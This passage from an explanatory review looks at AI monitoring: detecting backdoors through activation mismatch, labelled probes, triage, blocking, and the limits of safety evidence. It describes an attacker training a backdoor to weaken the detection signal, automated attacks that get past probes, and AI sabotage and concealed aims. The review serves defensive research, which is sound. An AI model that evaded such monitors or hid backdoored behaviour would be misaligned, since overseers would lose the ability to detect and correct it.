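Reviewers' findings can also improve other monitors, but not always. Adding six examples of cheating to the instructions given to language-model judges helped two weaker judges, but reduced the strongest judge's detection rate from 86 to 58 per cent at a 5 per cent false positive rate.

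### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

Haselhorst and colleagues compare models instead of runs, using the mismatch that remains after a trusted model has learned to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. One version of the score adds up the differences in direction over all layers:

$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(h_\ell^{\text{trusted}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

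The trusted model learns how the suspect model handles harmless prompts, but it can't learn a hidden behaviour that those prompts don't trigger. A trigger should therefore produce a large mismatch.

In eight models with backdoors, the average mismatch was 7 to 205 standard deviations higher on triggered prompts than on harmless ones. Prompts related to a trigger often stood out too, which helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. For example, one model produced a quotation from Voldemort when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of ordinary prompts. The signal was much weaker for suspected political censorship in a DeepSeek model, at 0.85 standard deviations.

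Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the trusted model's. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. That is true of their results, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once might accept the damage. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, and the Harry Potter group had dropped to 31st place.

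The approach requires a clean trusted model and a hidden behaviour with a narrow trigger. If the behaviour also occurs on common harmless prompts, the trusted model learns to imitate it and the mismatch disappears. The approach is therefore unsuitable for habitual misbehaviour, which *Hodoscope* can find if other models don't share the habit.

### Monitors trained on labels

Alfano and colleagues show how well an activation monitor trained on labelled examples can do when its builders know what they are looking for. Their probe reads the activations of Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI, at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on about a million passages that a language model had labelled as harmful or harmless under a policy on hacking.

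The thresholds were set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7 per cent. The probe flagged 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. These figures leave out passages that the labelling process couldn't classify with confidence, so they probably overstate performance on borderline cases.

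The researchers then replayed successful attacks by an automated attacker. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, a reduction of 93 per cent. But of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, 77 had at least one successful attack without the probe, and 16 still had an unflagged one with it. This reduction of 79 per cent is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying. The attacker in this test got no feedback from the probe, so a real one might find more attacks that the probe misses.

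A monitor trained on labelled examples depends on someone having already recognised the failure, and on the examples resembling what happens in deployment. Alfano and colleagues found that their deployment data was harder for the probe than their synthetic data. They didn't test whether a model could deliberately evade the probe.

### Do the original activations matter?

Much of the case for reading activations rests on the idea that they contain information the transcript doesn't. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on four open models. In one task, the user hinted at an answer and the model judged whether the writer of a forum post had behaved badly. The researchers kept the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, and trained monitors to predict whether it would have answered differently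 without the hint.

One monitor read the model's computations from the original conversation. The others read the same model's computations as it processed an altered version. The researchers paraphrased the post, pasted the whole conversation into a single message, or replayed it after a note describing it as a record of an earlier run. All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the original.

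The monitor with the original computations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. It did best on every model and in a second task involving hidden instructions to a coding agent, but its lead over the strongest alternative never exceeded 0.014. Its advantage was often larger on posts where paraphrasing changed whether the hint mattered.

So running the model again on a similar transcript recovered most of the useful information. An operator who wants to review a suspicious conversation later may lose little by storing only the text. The result doesn't show that an unrelated model would do as well with the text, because the same model probably computes similar states when it processes nearly the same words. The models also answered with a single token, in a task that gave no incentive to conceal anything, so the original activations could matter more when a model conceals its aims. These monitors were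 trained on labels, and it is still unknown whether an anomaly detector would lose more from the change of context.

### Will anyone act on an internal alarm?

Suppose an alarm goes off and reviewers find nothing they recognise as wrong. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to do something costly, such as withdrawing the model. In its example, a well-supported method for reading out what an AI expects to happen predicts that an action will have terrible consequences, but no human can understand how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't trigger a strong response, and that the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

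The essay gives no data for this forecast about people, but the argument seems especially strong for anomaly monitors. In the example of ten million events, an alarm raises the probability of failure from one in a million to about one in 13,000, without identifying the possible failure. A manager could reasonably decline to shut down a product on that basis.

The same essay argues that internal alarms are useful as prompts for investigation. An alarm might lead staff to an input on which the AI does something plainly bad, and that would be evidence others could check. Haselhorst and colleagues intend their rankings to be used this way. Staff have to limit the search, because with enough effort they may be able to make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also support one reading of a known incident, for example that an AI sabotaged research deliberately.

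Redwood Research adds that staff who trust the method can tighten their precautions without convincing everyone else. A company could also commit in advance to a specific response, so that nobody has to persuade others to act after an alarm. But Redwood Research accepts that an AI could get away with harmful actions without leaving persuasive evidence if those actions are too subtle for people to understand even with help.

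### Triage

The least demanding use of a monitor is triage, choosing which cases deserve a closer look. Suppose staff can review 1,000 of the ten million daily events. If they pick at random, they will find about one failure every 1,000 days. If they review the 1,000 events with the highest monitor scores, and those include even 20 per cent of the failures, they will find two a day. Only 0.2 per cent of the events they review will be failures, but they will find 2,000 times as many as they would by picking at random.

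A second automatic stage can reduce the work further. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed on about 8 per cent of cases, the combined system had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. A failure that gets a low score in the first stage never reaches the second, so reviewers should also check some cases that raised no alarm.

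Random checks can show how many failures the monitor misses if failures are fairly common. If 1 per cent of cases are failures and the monitor catches 76 per cent of them, 10,000 randomly chosen cases without an alarm should contain about 24 failures. If one case in a million is a failure, reviewers would have to read about four million cases without an alarm to find one missed failure.

### Blocking actions

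A monitor that automatically blocks actions interrupts someone's work with each false alarm. At the rate Alfano and colleagues measured on harmless coding sessions, a service with 100,000 such sessions a day would interrupt about 560. An anomaly detector could raise far more false alarms when new kinds of user arrive, as happened with the harmless Swahili conversations in MOOD.

Blocking also has to happen in time. Pramod and colleagues count a detection only if the first alarm comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the attack. In one of their examples, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. An alarm at message 71 would count as a success under most measures, but the attacker would already have the passwords. When attackers split a harmful goal into innocent-looking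 steps, the best monitors recognised the harmful conversations well overall (AUROC 0.95), but all the monitors were poor at raising the first alarm within this window.

Automatic blocking therefore suits labelled monitors better, or systems with such a narrow task that almost anything unusual is a reason to stop.

### Evidence that a system is safe

It is tempting to treat a long period without alarms as evidence of safety. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault that would show itself many times, and a 20 per cent chance that such a fault, if it exists, always looks typical. Months pass, and investigators find an innocent explanation for every alarm. They can rule out a visible fault, but the chance of a typical-looking one remains:

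$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

Further months without an alarm won't lower this figure. It also depends heavily on the guess of 20 per cent, and a guess of 50 per cent would give 5.3 per cent. The operator can't get a better estimate from the monitor, because its scores don't reveal faults that look typical.

An operator could plant known failures in the traffic to show that the monitor still catches failures of those kinds, and could reasonably promise that much. Haselhorst and colleagues say their own method should be used as one layer of evidence, "not as a safety certificate".

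The same caution applies to monitors that read text. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. This is good evidence that the agents weren't often doing things the monitor would rate as severe, but much weaker evidence against sabotage that looks like ordinary coding.
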